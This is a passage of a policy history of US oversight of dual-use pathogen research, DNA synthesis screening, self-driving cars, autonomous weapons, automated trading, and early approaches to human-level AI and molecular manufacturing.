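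The main disagreement was about how dangerous the modified viruses were. The majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's viruses seemed to be both, and that his paper would let someone misuse the work in the near term. They were less worried about Kawaoka's work because his group had used less virulent strains.

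Members also differed over the benefits. The majority hoped that knowing the mutations would help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. The majority also feared that if the United States held back useful information, other countries might cooperate less in preparing for a pandemic. The dissenters replied that H5N1 might evolve differently in nature, so officials could waste effort watching for the wrong mutations. They also made the serious objection that existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible virus in real time before it spread, so knowing the mutations would be of little use as a warning.

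Both sides agreed that the government should identify such problems before scientists did the research. They also wanted a way to give sensitive details only to people who needed them for public health or security. The NSABB said this raised complex questions, many of them legal.

Export controls made a compromise between secrecy and openness harder to arrange than it first appeared. US export rules generally exempt openly published information, so full publication avoided the problem, but details held back from a paper could lose that exemption. An American laboratory might then need a licence to send them to a health ministry abroad. The US government's dual-use policy warned that restricting publication could have consequences under export law.

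### The dual-use policy of March 2012

On 29 March 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the U.S. government published a policy for finding risky research earlier. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, Ebola, foot-and-mouth disease, and the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and smallpox.

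Work on one of these came under review if researchers could reasonably expect it to do at least one of seven things:

- make the pathogen or toxin more harmful
- undermine immunity or a vaccine without a medical or agricultural reason
- create resistance to treatment or make detection harder
- make the pathogen or toxin more stable or more easily spread
- change which species or tissues it could infect
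- make a population more vulnerable to it
- recreate a listed pathogen or toxin that no longer existed.

A project that met both conditions counted as "dual-use research of concern" only if its results could also be directly misused to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Officials could therefore examine a project on a listed pathogen and decide that it needed no special treatment.

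The agencies that funded or conducted the research reviewed it. They examined new proposals and progress reports, weighed the risks and benefits, and worked out a plan with the researchers. The agencies could ask for changes to an experiment, tighter security, or an agreement on how to communicate the results. If those measures were not enough, an agency could ask the researchers to withhold details. It could also consider classifying the work, or refuse or end funding.

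This policy would have covered the two H5N1 studies, since they concerned a listed virus and its ability to spread. NIH could have discussed the risks with the researchers before funding the experiments, although it might still have funded them. Its powers over existing grants were less certain. Under the policy, an agency that could not change the terms of a grant, or did not want to, was supposed to seek voluntary cooperation.

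The policy covered only research that the government funded or conducted, so it did not apply to privately funded work. Reviewing experiments that a company paid for itself would have required a separate legal power. The federal rules on select agents did apply to private laboratories, but they mainly concerned who could hold dangerous pathogens and how to keep them secure. A private laboratory could comply with those rules and still publish results that others might misuse.

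The policy also made agencies judge projects they had themselves chosen to fund or run. They had to report the number of risky projects to the President's homeland security adviser, at first within 90 days and then twice a year, but did not have to tell the public. The NSABB called the policy an important first step but still wanted specific guidance on "gain-of-function" research, meaning experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily.

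### The funding pause of 2014

A second policy, issued on 24 September 2014, gave universities and other research institutions a formal role. HHS said that institutions knew their own research best and were well placed to find risky projects. They had to comply from 24 September 2015, according to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*. The White House's *Strengthening Safety and Security across the U.S. Life Sciences Research Enterprise* linked the government's wider effort to a recent series of accidents at American laboratories.

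The following month the government stopped funding new gain-of-function studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more easily spread among mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work to pause voluntarily, whoever was paying for it. The 2012 policy had not covered work on SARS or MERS because its list included no coronaviruses. The pause was the closest the government had come to the kind of moratorium that the bioethics commission had rejected for synthetic biology, though it applied to a much narrower field.

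The government lifted the pause in December 2017, after publishing guidance on reviewing individual proposals. In 2024 it issued a single policy covering both dual-use research and pathogens that scientists had made more likely to cause a pandemic.

### US policy since May 2025

President Trump ordered a replacement for the 2024 policy on 5 May 2025, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The order also suspended federally funded research that might count as dangerous gain-of-function work. NIH issued instructions on the order in May and June, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

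The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. It keeps seven categories of outcome much like those of 2012 but drops the list of pathogens. The ban covers any project that has a substantial risk of producing one of these outcomes and could seriously harm society. It can therefore cover work on a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but scientists have to make harder judgments about whether their work qualifies.

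If a project might produce one of these outcomes but does not clearly fall under the ban, it goes through several steps:

1. The lead researcher declares the risk in writing, and a committee at the institution helps to analyse it.
2. If an agency is considering funding the project, the researcher and committee submit a full assessment and a plan to prevent dangerous results.
3. A new independent body reviews the plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation.
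4. The agency decides whether to fund the work, and the institution checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the plan.

A researcher who unexpectedly finds that a project may be dangerous gain-of-function work must stop and notify the agency within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project carries no such risk, a stronger check than any in the 2012 policy.

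The ban generally exempts purely computational research, even if it involves designing new biological agents, but it does apply to proposals to make dangerous agents designed this way. The White House science office is to set up a group to monitor advances that combine biology and AI.

Wain-Hobson, a virologist who has long criticised gain-of-function research, welcomed the policy. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), Wain-Hobson reads it as prohibiting experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Other specialists fear it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026). The policy allows the development of essential medical products, so much will depend on how reviewers separate that work from research they consider too dangerous.

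The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place. The policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to set up the independent body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees. NIH has also proposed a broader laboratory safety policy covering all biohazards in its *Request for Comment* (2026), and took comments until 19 October.

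Federal oversight still covers privately funded research only in part. An institution that receives federal life-science money must now examine all its research in this field and report risky projects that others paid for. Laboratories with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to make similar checks, though neglecting them may hurt their chances of winning federal funds later. The U.S. government acknowledges that stopping all such research would require a new law.

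The rules on DNA orders have developed similarly. In 2024 the White House required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A stricter policy followed on 5 November 2026. It requires suppliers to verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology will test the screening systems. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

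The US DNA screening policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Major American DNA suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole US market. Bills on screening were before both houses of Congress in November 2026, 16 years after HHS first asked companies to check orders voluntarily.

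## Self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and automated trading

Governments oversaw automated systems only according to how they were used, and left each use to the authority already responsible for it. Officials reviewing pathogen research, by contrast, could consider what an experiment might lead to before it was funded. Neither the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons nor the 2013 federal statement on self-driving cars used the term "artificial intelligence".

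Overseeing each use separately let the authorities focus on harms they already wanted to prevent, such as a crash or an attack on the wrong target, without settling what counted as AI. Gregory Allen gives an example in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it detects with a library of enemy radars, and attacks a match without anyone's approval. The Harpy is decades old and can run on conventional software, so a rule limited to machine learning might have missed it. Under this separate oversight, however, nobody was responsible for the methods the uses had in common.

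### The first state laws on self-driving cars

Nevada passed the first state law expressly allowing self-driving cars in 2011, and Florida and California followed in 2012. *Recent Developments in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a June 2013 briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists these three states and the District of Columbia as the only places with such laws. Michigan and Texas were working on similar laws.

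Some states had passed laws permitting self-driving cars under certain conditions, and officials there were still writing the detailed rules on testing. Companies did not necessarily need such a law, because states whose laws did not mention self-driving cars had not necessarily prohibited them. The states that legislated gave companies legal certainty and could set conditions in return. Other states might have had less control over tests on their roads.

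Crowell & Moring thought the technology had "far outpaced the law", but in one respect the law was ahead. Several states treated whoever switched on the system as the driver, even if that person was not in the car, although federal officials knew of no prototype that could use public roads without someone in the driver's seat ready to take over.

### The federal statement of May 2013

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while states license drivers. Self-driving software fits this division badly because it is part of the vehicle but does the driver's job. Companies and some states hoping to attract tests had asked NHTSA for advice. The agency replied on 30 May 2013 with its *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, which did not bind the states.

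NHTSA first sorted vehicles into five levels, because people were using the same words for very different technologies.

| Level | What the car does | What the driver does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | May give warnings, but does not steer, brake or accelerate by itself | Drives | Lane departure warning |
| 1: function-specific | Controls or assists with one function, or several that work independently | Stays in overall control, with hands on the wheel or feet on the pedals | Cruise control |
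| 2: combined function | Controls at least two main functions together | Can take hands and feet off the controls, but must watch the road and be ready to take over without warning | Adaptive cruise control combined with lane centring |
| 3: limited self-driving | Does all the safety-critical driving in certain conditions | Need not watch constantly, but must take over when asked, with comfortable notice | A car that hands back control before roadworks |
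| 4: full self-driving | Drives for the whole trip | Gives a destination | None known in 2013 |

The levels depend on how attentive the driver must be, so a higher level is not always safer. A Level 2 driver has little to do but may have to take control at any moment. NHTSA planned to study how people behaved in this situation over short and long periods. Its advice to the states covered only Levels 3 and 4, although Level 2 systems were closer to reaching ordinary drivers.

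### Testing, but not general use

NHTSA recommended that states allow self-driving cars on public roads only for testing. A state that followed its advice would have put a company through roughly these steps:

1. Earlier tests. The company certifies that the car has driven a certain number of miles by itself without incident, and hands over data from those tests.
2. A safety plan. It explains how it will limit the risk to other road users and in what conditions it wants to test. The state can restrict it to, say, motorways or areas with light traffic.
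3. A qualified driver. The driver holds a special licence or endorsement, after passing a test and either taking the manufacturer's course or driving the car for a minimum number of hours. The driver sits behind the wheel and can take over at once, for example by pressing a button or braking.
4. Reports. The company tells the state about every crash or near crash in self-driving mode, or while the car is leaving that mode. It also reports each time the car prompts the driver to take over because the system has failed or cannot cope with the conditions.
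5. Records. In a crash, the car stores its sensor data and a note of whether the automated system was in control.

NHTSA did not suggest a number of miles for the first step, and a small number would have been unlikely to reveal rare failures. If a car failed dangerously once every 100,000 miles on average, it would have about a 90% chance of completing 10,000 miles without a dangerous failure.

The takeover reports were a better idea. Crashes are rare and test drivers prevent many of them, so a state that collected only crash reports would learn slowly. But NHTSA asked only about takeovers that the car had prompted. If a driver braked because the car had failed to detect a cyclist, the company would not have had to report it unless it counted as a near crash. The most worrying failures, in which the system did not detect its own error, could have gone unrecorded.

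NHTSA opposed state safety standards for the technology itself. It did not believe that detailed regulation by either the states or the federal government was "feasible at this time", because there were very few Level 3 systems, their specifications kept changing, and it knew of no Level 4 systems. It also feared that premature rules would slow the development of safer cars. If a state let the public use self-driving cars anyway, NHTSA wanted it to at least require a specially licensed driver in the driver's seat.

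NHTSA was willing to regulate automation that it knew how to test. It had already required electronic stability control, a Level 1 technology that helps prevent skids, on new light vehicles starting with the 2011 model year. It was developing tests for automatic braking and expected to decide within a year whether to consider a rule on it. Higher levels of automation were harder to regulate because nobody could yet describe what a safe system had to do. For instance, engineers did not know how a car would operate when snow hid the road markings and signs its sensors relied on.

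NHTSA planned research to fill the gap. It expected to finish the first phase of its work on handing control between car and driver within two years, and the first phase on the reliability and security of electronic controls in three to four. Basic performance requirements, which it might turn into binding standards, would take about four years, until 2017 at the earliest. The programme had no separate funding, so the agency would have to use whatever research money was available unless Congress granted more. Senators had shown great enthusiasm for the technology at a recent hearing, although Jay Rockefeller, who chaired the committee, shared the agency's worry about moving too fast.

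In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, eight years after it had encouraged states to collect such reports. In 2025 the US still had no federal standard for how well the driving software had to perform, and states still set their own conditions for using it.

### The Pentagon's directive of November 2012

The military wrote its rules on autonomous weapons before it had a pressing case to decide. On 21 November 2012 Ashton Carter, the deputy secretary of defence, signed the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first public policy on the subject by any country. The directive was partly a way to make autonomy usable. That summer the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to the Federation of American Scientists.

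The department's stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks that harmed people or objects the operators had not meant to target. It divided weapons according to who chose the target:

- A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.
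- A human-supervised autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

However sophisticated its guidance, a missile that could steer itself a long way to a ship was still semi-autonomous if an officer had picked the ship. The department also counted as semi-autonomous some missiles that look for their target only after launch, as long as crews followed procedures that made it likely that only the chosen target would be in view. The line between the first two categories therefore depended partly on how people used a weapon, and an inspector could not always tell which category it belonged to by examining the hardware.

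The directive required every weapon it covered to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department did not define "appropriate". A 2018 government paper, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), explained that the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The research service adds that human judgment could consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and did not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who sent an autonomous weapon into an area containing only enemy vessels might meet the standard even if no one approved the individual shots.

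### How the review worked

A military service that wanted a new weapon with some autonomy had to go through these stages:

1. Coverage. The directive did not apply to systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed drones and other unarmed unmanned vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steered by hand, mines or unexploded ordnance.
2. The ordinary route. Three groups of weapons needed only the usual approvals. They were semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised weapons that defended bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack and did not target people; and autonomous weapons that used non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.
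3. Review before development. Any other weapon needed approval from the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer. They checked that the design allowed for human judgment, that the weapon would end an attack within the intended time or ask for instructions, and that it had safeguards against failure and tampering. They also needed a test plan and a preliminary legal review.
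4. Review before fielding. The same three officials had to approve the finished weapon. By then the service had to show test results under realistic conditions, adequate training, controls that operators could readily understand, and a full legal review.
5. Later changes. The service had to test the weapon again after changing it, to make sure that the change had not weakened its safety features.

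The deputy secretary could waive most of the senior review in cases of "urgent military operational need", but not the legal review.

Another rule barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned aircraft from choosing their own targets if they lost contact with their operators. Without this rule, an enemy could have made such a weapon autonomous by jamming its communications link.

The department gave no reason for exempting cyberspace systems. CSIS counts cyber weapons and missile defences among the kinds of autonomous weapon that dozens of militaries already used and broadly accepted, which may explain the exemption. But wide use does not make an attack program safe, and software can act faster than an operator can intervene.

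### A moratorium or a procedure?

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons two days before Carter signed the directive. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* called the directive a positive step but too weak, and described it as in effect a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons, with waivers.

The directive listed which weapons could use the ordinary route, and the rest needed approval from three senior officials. CSIS and the Congressional Research Service both stress that the policy banned nothing, but in 2021 an army colonel working on defences against drones still said that existing policy required a person to authorise an attack. CSIS replies that he was "simply wrong", and that his kind of work could often have qualified for the ordinary route.

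The two sides also defined "autonomous weapon" differently. Human Rights Watch thought fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. It excluded automatic defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun, because these follow a set sequence in a structured environment. The department's definition covered weapons like the Harpy, which had existed for decades. The ban campaigners wanted would therefore have covered fewer weapons than the Pentagon's term suggests, but it would have needed a way to tell "automatic" from "autonomous".

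Some of the campaigners' criticisms hold up well under either reading. They asked whether one operator supervising a dozen weapons would meet the standard of appropriate judgment, which the directive did not specify. They also pointed out that it did not define "urgent" need. The rules did not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which was then carrying out drone strikes. The rules also allowed the weapons to be exported under existing procedures, which would end the United States' exclusive control of them.

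Human Rights Watch had more fundamental doubts about testing. The department wanted proof that a weapon would work as expected against "adaptive adversaries", but an enemy who adapts will do things that the testers did not think of. This is a problem for all weapons, but it is worse for autonomous ones because nobody may be watching to notice that the situation has changed.

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 directive. In an annotated edition of its successor, published in *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023) presents the 2012 directive mainly as a set of instructions to a large bureaucracy and acknowledges gaps in it. It did not make clear whom a military service should approach to start a review, and the Pentagon's purchasing process did not require anyone to ask whether a weapon needed one. The campaigners worried that officials would approve too much, but in the system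 Scharre describes, a weapon might never have reached those officials.

By 2022, nearly ten years after the directive took effect, no part of the department had submitted a weapon for senior review. CSIS sees this as perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the review was, and getting three such senior signatures was certainly hard. But there may also have been no submissions because some officers wrongly believed that autonomous weapons were forbidden, or because most of what the services wanted fitted the ordinary route. The department could not be sure that it had identified every weapon that needed review, because the purchasing process had no compulsory check.

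### Talks at the United Nations

Countries began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The early talks were informal meetings of experts, and a formal group of government experts took over in 2017. The forum works by consensus, so a few determined states can prevent an agreement. By 2022, its members had still not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons.

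In the talks, the United States used the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from its own directive, which Scharre calls a centrepiece of the American position. Campaigners wanted "meaningful human control", which suggests a person more closely involved in each attack. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US government does not support one and argues that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. In November 2023 it issued a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later.

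### The 2023 reissue and later changes

Human Rights Watch had worried that the directive might lapse after ten years. The Pentagon instead replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The human judgment standard stayed the same word for word. Several other parts became stricter or clearer:

- Autonomous weapons had to keep their attacks within an intended area as well as an intended time. Scharre takes this to rule out weapons with no limits on where or how long they operate.
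- A weapon with any autonomous mode needed senior review unless one of the exemptions applied, and so did an approved weapon after a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or surroundings.
- An operator could no longer claim to have selected a "specific target group" by naming a type of target. A particular formation of tanks qualified, but a model of tank did not.
- Purchasing rules had to include a record of why a weapon did not need senior review, and a new working group would advise the services on the question. This dealt with the gaps that Scharre had described.

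Other changes loosened the policy. Tests now had to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon would work, rather than "ensure" it. This was a more realistic standard for testing, and it was a tacit concession to part of the campaigners' argument. Supervised weapons no longer needed senior review to defend a base from a distance or protect vehicles with nobody on board. Scharre notes that people near a malfunctioning weapon can shut it down by hand, which may be impossible if the nearest operator is far away. The new waiver clause also omitted the explicit exception for legal reviews, although another paragraph still required the services to conduct them.

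The 2023 version mentioned AI repeatedly. It required AI in weapons to follow the department's 2020 ethical principles and to be understandable to the people responsible for it. The definitions still did not depend on AI. A defence official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) said that not all autonomous weapons would use AI, though its role was likely to grow.

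Congress had no formal part in the original process, but it has since required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to send a yearly report, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed. A law for fiscal year 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, also requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers.

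On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update to the policy within 90 days, and a review every year after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum called for faster adoption of AI, but also for systems that commanders could monitor and correct. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Two months before the order, the military had revised its guidance on choosing targets. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, Bloomberg reporters who saw the document found that it anticipated AI starting actions while people monitored them. A Pentagon official told the reporters that a human was always in the loop for critical decisions, a stronger assurance than the directive has ever contained.

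CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, published after the June order, argues for widening the definition to include the software that combines sensor data and picks targets, as well as the drone or missile that carries out the attack. The 2012 categories are weak here because they class a weapon as semi-autonomous even when software recommends hundreds of targets and an officer approves each one in seconds, possibly using very little judgment.

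The Pentagon may also be short of people to apply its principles. GAO examined 10 of the department's more than 300 AI projects in October 2026, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, and four said the system's requirements did not match the department's guidelines on responsible AI. The office that teaches those guidelines had filled three of its 10 posts as of February. Meanwhile, in September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set October 2027 as the target for a new command for autonomous warfare, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

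### Automated trading

Financial regulators acted on automated trading after things had gone wrong. By 2010 computer programs were placing much of the trading in American shares, often faster than a person could follow. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, share prices plunged and then largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. Some shares briefly traded at prices far from their normal value, and the exchanges later cancelled many of those trades.

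The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures, investigated together. Their staff took months to reconstruct events that lasted well under an hour. They attributed a leading role to an automated program that was selling a large number of stock-index futures, which are contracts to trade at a future date at a price tied to a share index. The program adjusted its sales to recent trading volume, without regard to price.

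A program that sells a fixed share of recent trading volume can deepen a fall in prices, because heavy trading usually, but not always, means that there are plenty of buyers. Suppose the program aims to make up 10% of trading. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, it sells 1,000 in the next. If other programs then start passing the same contracts rapidly among themselves, volume might rise to 30,000, and the program sells 3,000 although no new buyers have arrived. Prices fall further, and cautious traders switch off their own systems, which leaves even fewer buyers. The market as a whole can fail while each program does exactly what its owner intended, so a regulator could have inspected each one and found nothing wrong.

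The investigation was slow partly because no one had a complete record. Shares traded on many exchanges and private platforms, each with its own data, and futures traded elsewhere under a different regulator. The authorities could demand records from the firms they regulated, but then had to combine them.

In response, exchanges began to pause trading in an individual share after a sharp price move, which gave people time to check whether the price made sense. The SEC required brokers to have controls to stop erroneous orders before they reached the market. It also ordered the exchanges to build a single audit trail so that investigators could follow an order from start to finish.

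The controls on brokers soon failed to prevent a major trading error. In August 2012, Knight Capital, a large share-trading firm, started using new software that it had not installed properly on all its servers. This reactivated an old piece of code, which sent out a flood of unintended orders. The firm lost hundreds of millions of dollars in less than an hour, and investors soon had to rescue it. The SEC's rule was already in force, and the commission later penalised Knight for inadequate controls.

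Knight's failure was much simpler than the flash crash. One firm had made an ordinary mistake that better procedures could have caught. The rule still had some value, because it let the SEC punish the firm without proving that anyone had meant to manipulate the market. But the SEC generally relied on brokers to design and check their own controls, and it learned that Knight's were inadequate only after the firm had lost the money.

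### What prompted the rules, and what the authorities could find out

| | What prompted action | What the authorities could learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Companies wanted to test on public roads, and some states wanted to attract them | States could demand test data and reports in return for permission | No agreed standard for judging the data |
| Autonomous weapons | Officials expected the technology and wanted to prevent failures | The Pentagon could require any test from its own services | Outsiders learned little, and services might not submit a weapon |
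| Automated trading | Sudden losses in the market | Regulators could demand firms' records | Nobody had a combined record of the whole market |

The Pentagon could act early because it bought and used the weapons as well as overseeing them. It did not need a new law, and it could refuse to buy an autonomous weapon. But it also had less reason to be strict, since the officials who reviewed a weapon worked for the department that wanted it. Market regulators were independent of the trading firms, but had little reason to suspect a particular trading program until it caused trouble.

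The potential harm from waiting also differed. Exchanges could cancel some of the worst trades of May 2010, but nobody can undo a missile strike or a fatal crash. This permanence is a good reason to review weapons in advance and to keep a trained driver in a test car. It does not fully explain why trading firms had so much freedom, since most of Knight's trades stood and the firm lost money.

The agencies overseeing self-driving cars and autonomous weapons faced much the same technical problem of how to return control to a person in time. NHTSA planned to study it, and the Pentagon required controls that trained operators could understand. Neither policy set a minimum time for the person to respond, although a driver who has stopped watching the road or an operator supervising a dozen weapons may need longer to react than they have.

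## Human-level AI and molecular manufacturing

Neither human-level AI nor molecular manufacturing existed in the early 2010s, and no agency was responsible for overseeing research on them. Agencies did oversee self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and trading programs, because people already used them or soon would. The closest thing to an official instruction on human-level AI or molecular manufacturing was a clause in the nanotechnology act that Congress passed in 2003.

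### The AI clause in the nanotechnology act

U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* gave the use of nanotechnology to develop superhuman AI as one example of a societal concern for the federal programme to consider, and its use to enhance human intelligence as another. The programme had to address such concerns in four ways:

- set up research on them and spread the results widely
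- make the new nanotechnology research centres include work on them
- combine this work with the technical research as far as possible
- hold regular public discussions, for instance through citizens' panels.

All four activities were ways of producing knowledge or debate, and none gave an official the power to stop a project or required a researcher to report one. The programme could also do all four without anyone studying AI, which was only an example of a concern.

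The National Science and Technology Council oversaw the programme, and a coordination office arranged the public discussions. An outside advisory panel had to assess whether the programme was dealing with societal concerns adequately, as did the National Research Council in its regular reviews. The Science and Technology Council also had to tell Congress each year how much the programme was spending on these concerns. But it could give one total for all of them, in which case Congress would not have known whether any of the money went to work on AI.

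Congress required the National Research Council, in its first review, to consider whether the country needed standards, guidelines or strategies for developing nanotechnology responsibly. The topics included self-replicating machines, their release into the environment, and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI. The council published this one-time study in 2006, and no one was required to return to the question as AI improved.

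The programme's 2011 strategic plan made responsible development one of its four goals. In practice this mostly meant health and environmental safety, along with social research at university centres. The President's science advisers, who served as the advisory panel, focused their 2010 review on management, research results and safety. There is little sign that anyone in these years used the clause to examine superhuman AI.

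Those priorities were reasonable, since nanomaterials were already on sale and superhuman AI did not exist. But the clause could also have covered research on faster computer chips, which might help to develop AI. The official definition of nanotechnology includes work at 1 to 100 nanometres, and chips already had features that small. Officials could have treated this research as a use of nanotechnology and asked what it might lead to.

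### Governments paid for AI research

Governments dealt with AI mainly by funding it. In the United States, the main funders included the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), its counterpart for the intelligence services, and the National Science Foundation. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified research in AI-related technologies in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

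Much of this money went to systems with a specific purpose. DARPA paid for a "digital tutor" that taught Navy recruits to manage computer networks, and the recruits often outscored Navy experts with seven to ten years' experience on tests. Congress also pushed for more automation, telling the armed forces in 2000 to make a third of their deep-strike aircraft unmanned by 2010 and a third of their ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015 (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*).

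In 2012, the government began attaching safety conditions to grants for research on dangerous pathogens. There was no comparable policy for AI research, and a grant-based policy would not have covered companies that used their own money. A private company could try to build human-level AI without asking permission or telling any public body.

The sociologist James Hughes wrote in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (2007) that the only international rules on selling computer systems that might develop a will of their own concerned intellectual property. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of some militarily important systems, such as encryption software. But export controls apply when something crosses a border, and a company could do all its research within one country.

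In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general AI. According to press reports at the time, Google agreed to set up an internal ethics board as part of the deal. DeepMind's founders obtained this safeguard through the sale, and no government required it. No official had a right to sit on the board or see its conclusions, and Google did not publish its members' names. Competition authorities can examine a takeover, but they generally consider whether it will harm competition, not whether the research is safe.

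### Ban it, classify it or regulate it lightly

Molecular manufacturing had prompted a fuller debate about regulation than human-level AI had, although it was no closer to existing. While the nanotechnology act awaited the President's signature, *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003) set out three options for governments: prohibit the research, confine it to the military, or regulate it modestly and leave most of it to civilians.

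The case for prohibition owed much to Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In 2000 Joy called on humanity to "relinquish" some research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because the products might be able to copy themselves. In the best-known scenario, "grey goo", tiny machines escape and turn everything around them into more machines. Hughes cites an estimate by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that the machines could consume all living matter on Earth in about a week. But Freitas also found that they would probably starve, burn themselves up, or spread slowly enough for people to respond.

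Reynolds gave four reasons why a ban would fail:

- Definition: a ban on "assemblers", the machines that would put molecules in place, would allow most of the research needed to build one. A broader ban would catch chip-making and much of biotechnology.
- Concealment: researchers used computers and microscopes that they could often build themselves. Inspectors would have nothing like a uranium enrichment plant to look for.
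- Bureaucracy: scientists would need approval for any work close to the banned area, which would slow legitimate research without stopping secret projects.
- Perfection: a ban that stopped 99.999% of the research could still leave a hostile state with a monopoly, and other countries without the knowledge to defend themselves.

The argument about perfection is weaker than the others. Controls on nuclear weapons are imperfect but still make the weapons harder to obtain. An imperfect ban is useless only if a single project is enough to cause a catastrophe and the ban does not delay it for long. Reynolds's argument about definition is stronger, because researchers looking for grants had stretched the word "nanotechnology" to cover very different things.

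Military control would have followed the example of nuclear research, in which some information was "born classified", or secret from the moment anyone discovered it. This could keep a powerful technology from enemies for a while, but it could also produce absurd results. Reynolds repeats the story of a small company that tried to patent an invention and learned that it included a secret idea used in making nuclear material. By law, its staff could not keep using their own invention without security clearance.

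Reynolds thought secrecy would also make the technology less safe, since fewer people could find mistakes. Secrecy might deprive civilians of medical treatments or leave military officials to decide who received them. Admiral David Jeremiah had warned in 1995 that restrictions could hold back commercial developers while people who ignored the rules gained a permanent lead.

Reynolds preferred modest regulation, modeled on the early rules for genetic engineering. In 1974 scientists called for a halt to experiments that might create dangerous bacteria or viruses. They met the following year at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health then applied to the research it funded. Many companies followed them voluntarily. Similar rules for molecular manufacturing could require laboratories to be secure and self-copying machines to depend on an ingredient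 not found in nature. Reynolds was more worried about deliberate misuse than accidents, and also considered export controls and limiting access to licensed professionals.

Hughes agreed that a ban was unrealistic but thought self-regulation by scientists, or by individual countries, was far too weak. He wanted international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories, backed by sanctions and ultimately force. Satellites might detect the heat from escaped machines. His own account of arms control shows how difficult this would be. The United States and Russia had never accepted inspections of nuclear sites at any time and place, and the treaty against biological weapons had no means of enforcement. Molecular manufacturing would have needed more intrusive inspections than either, for a danger that nobody had yet observed.

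### Why nobody regulated molecular manufacturing

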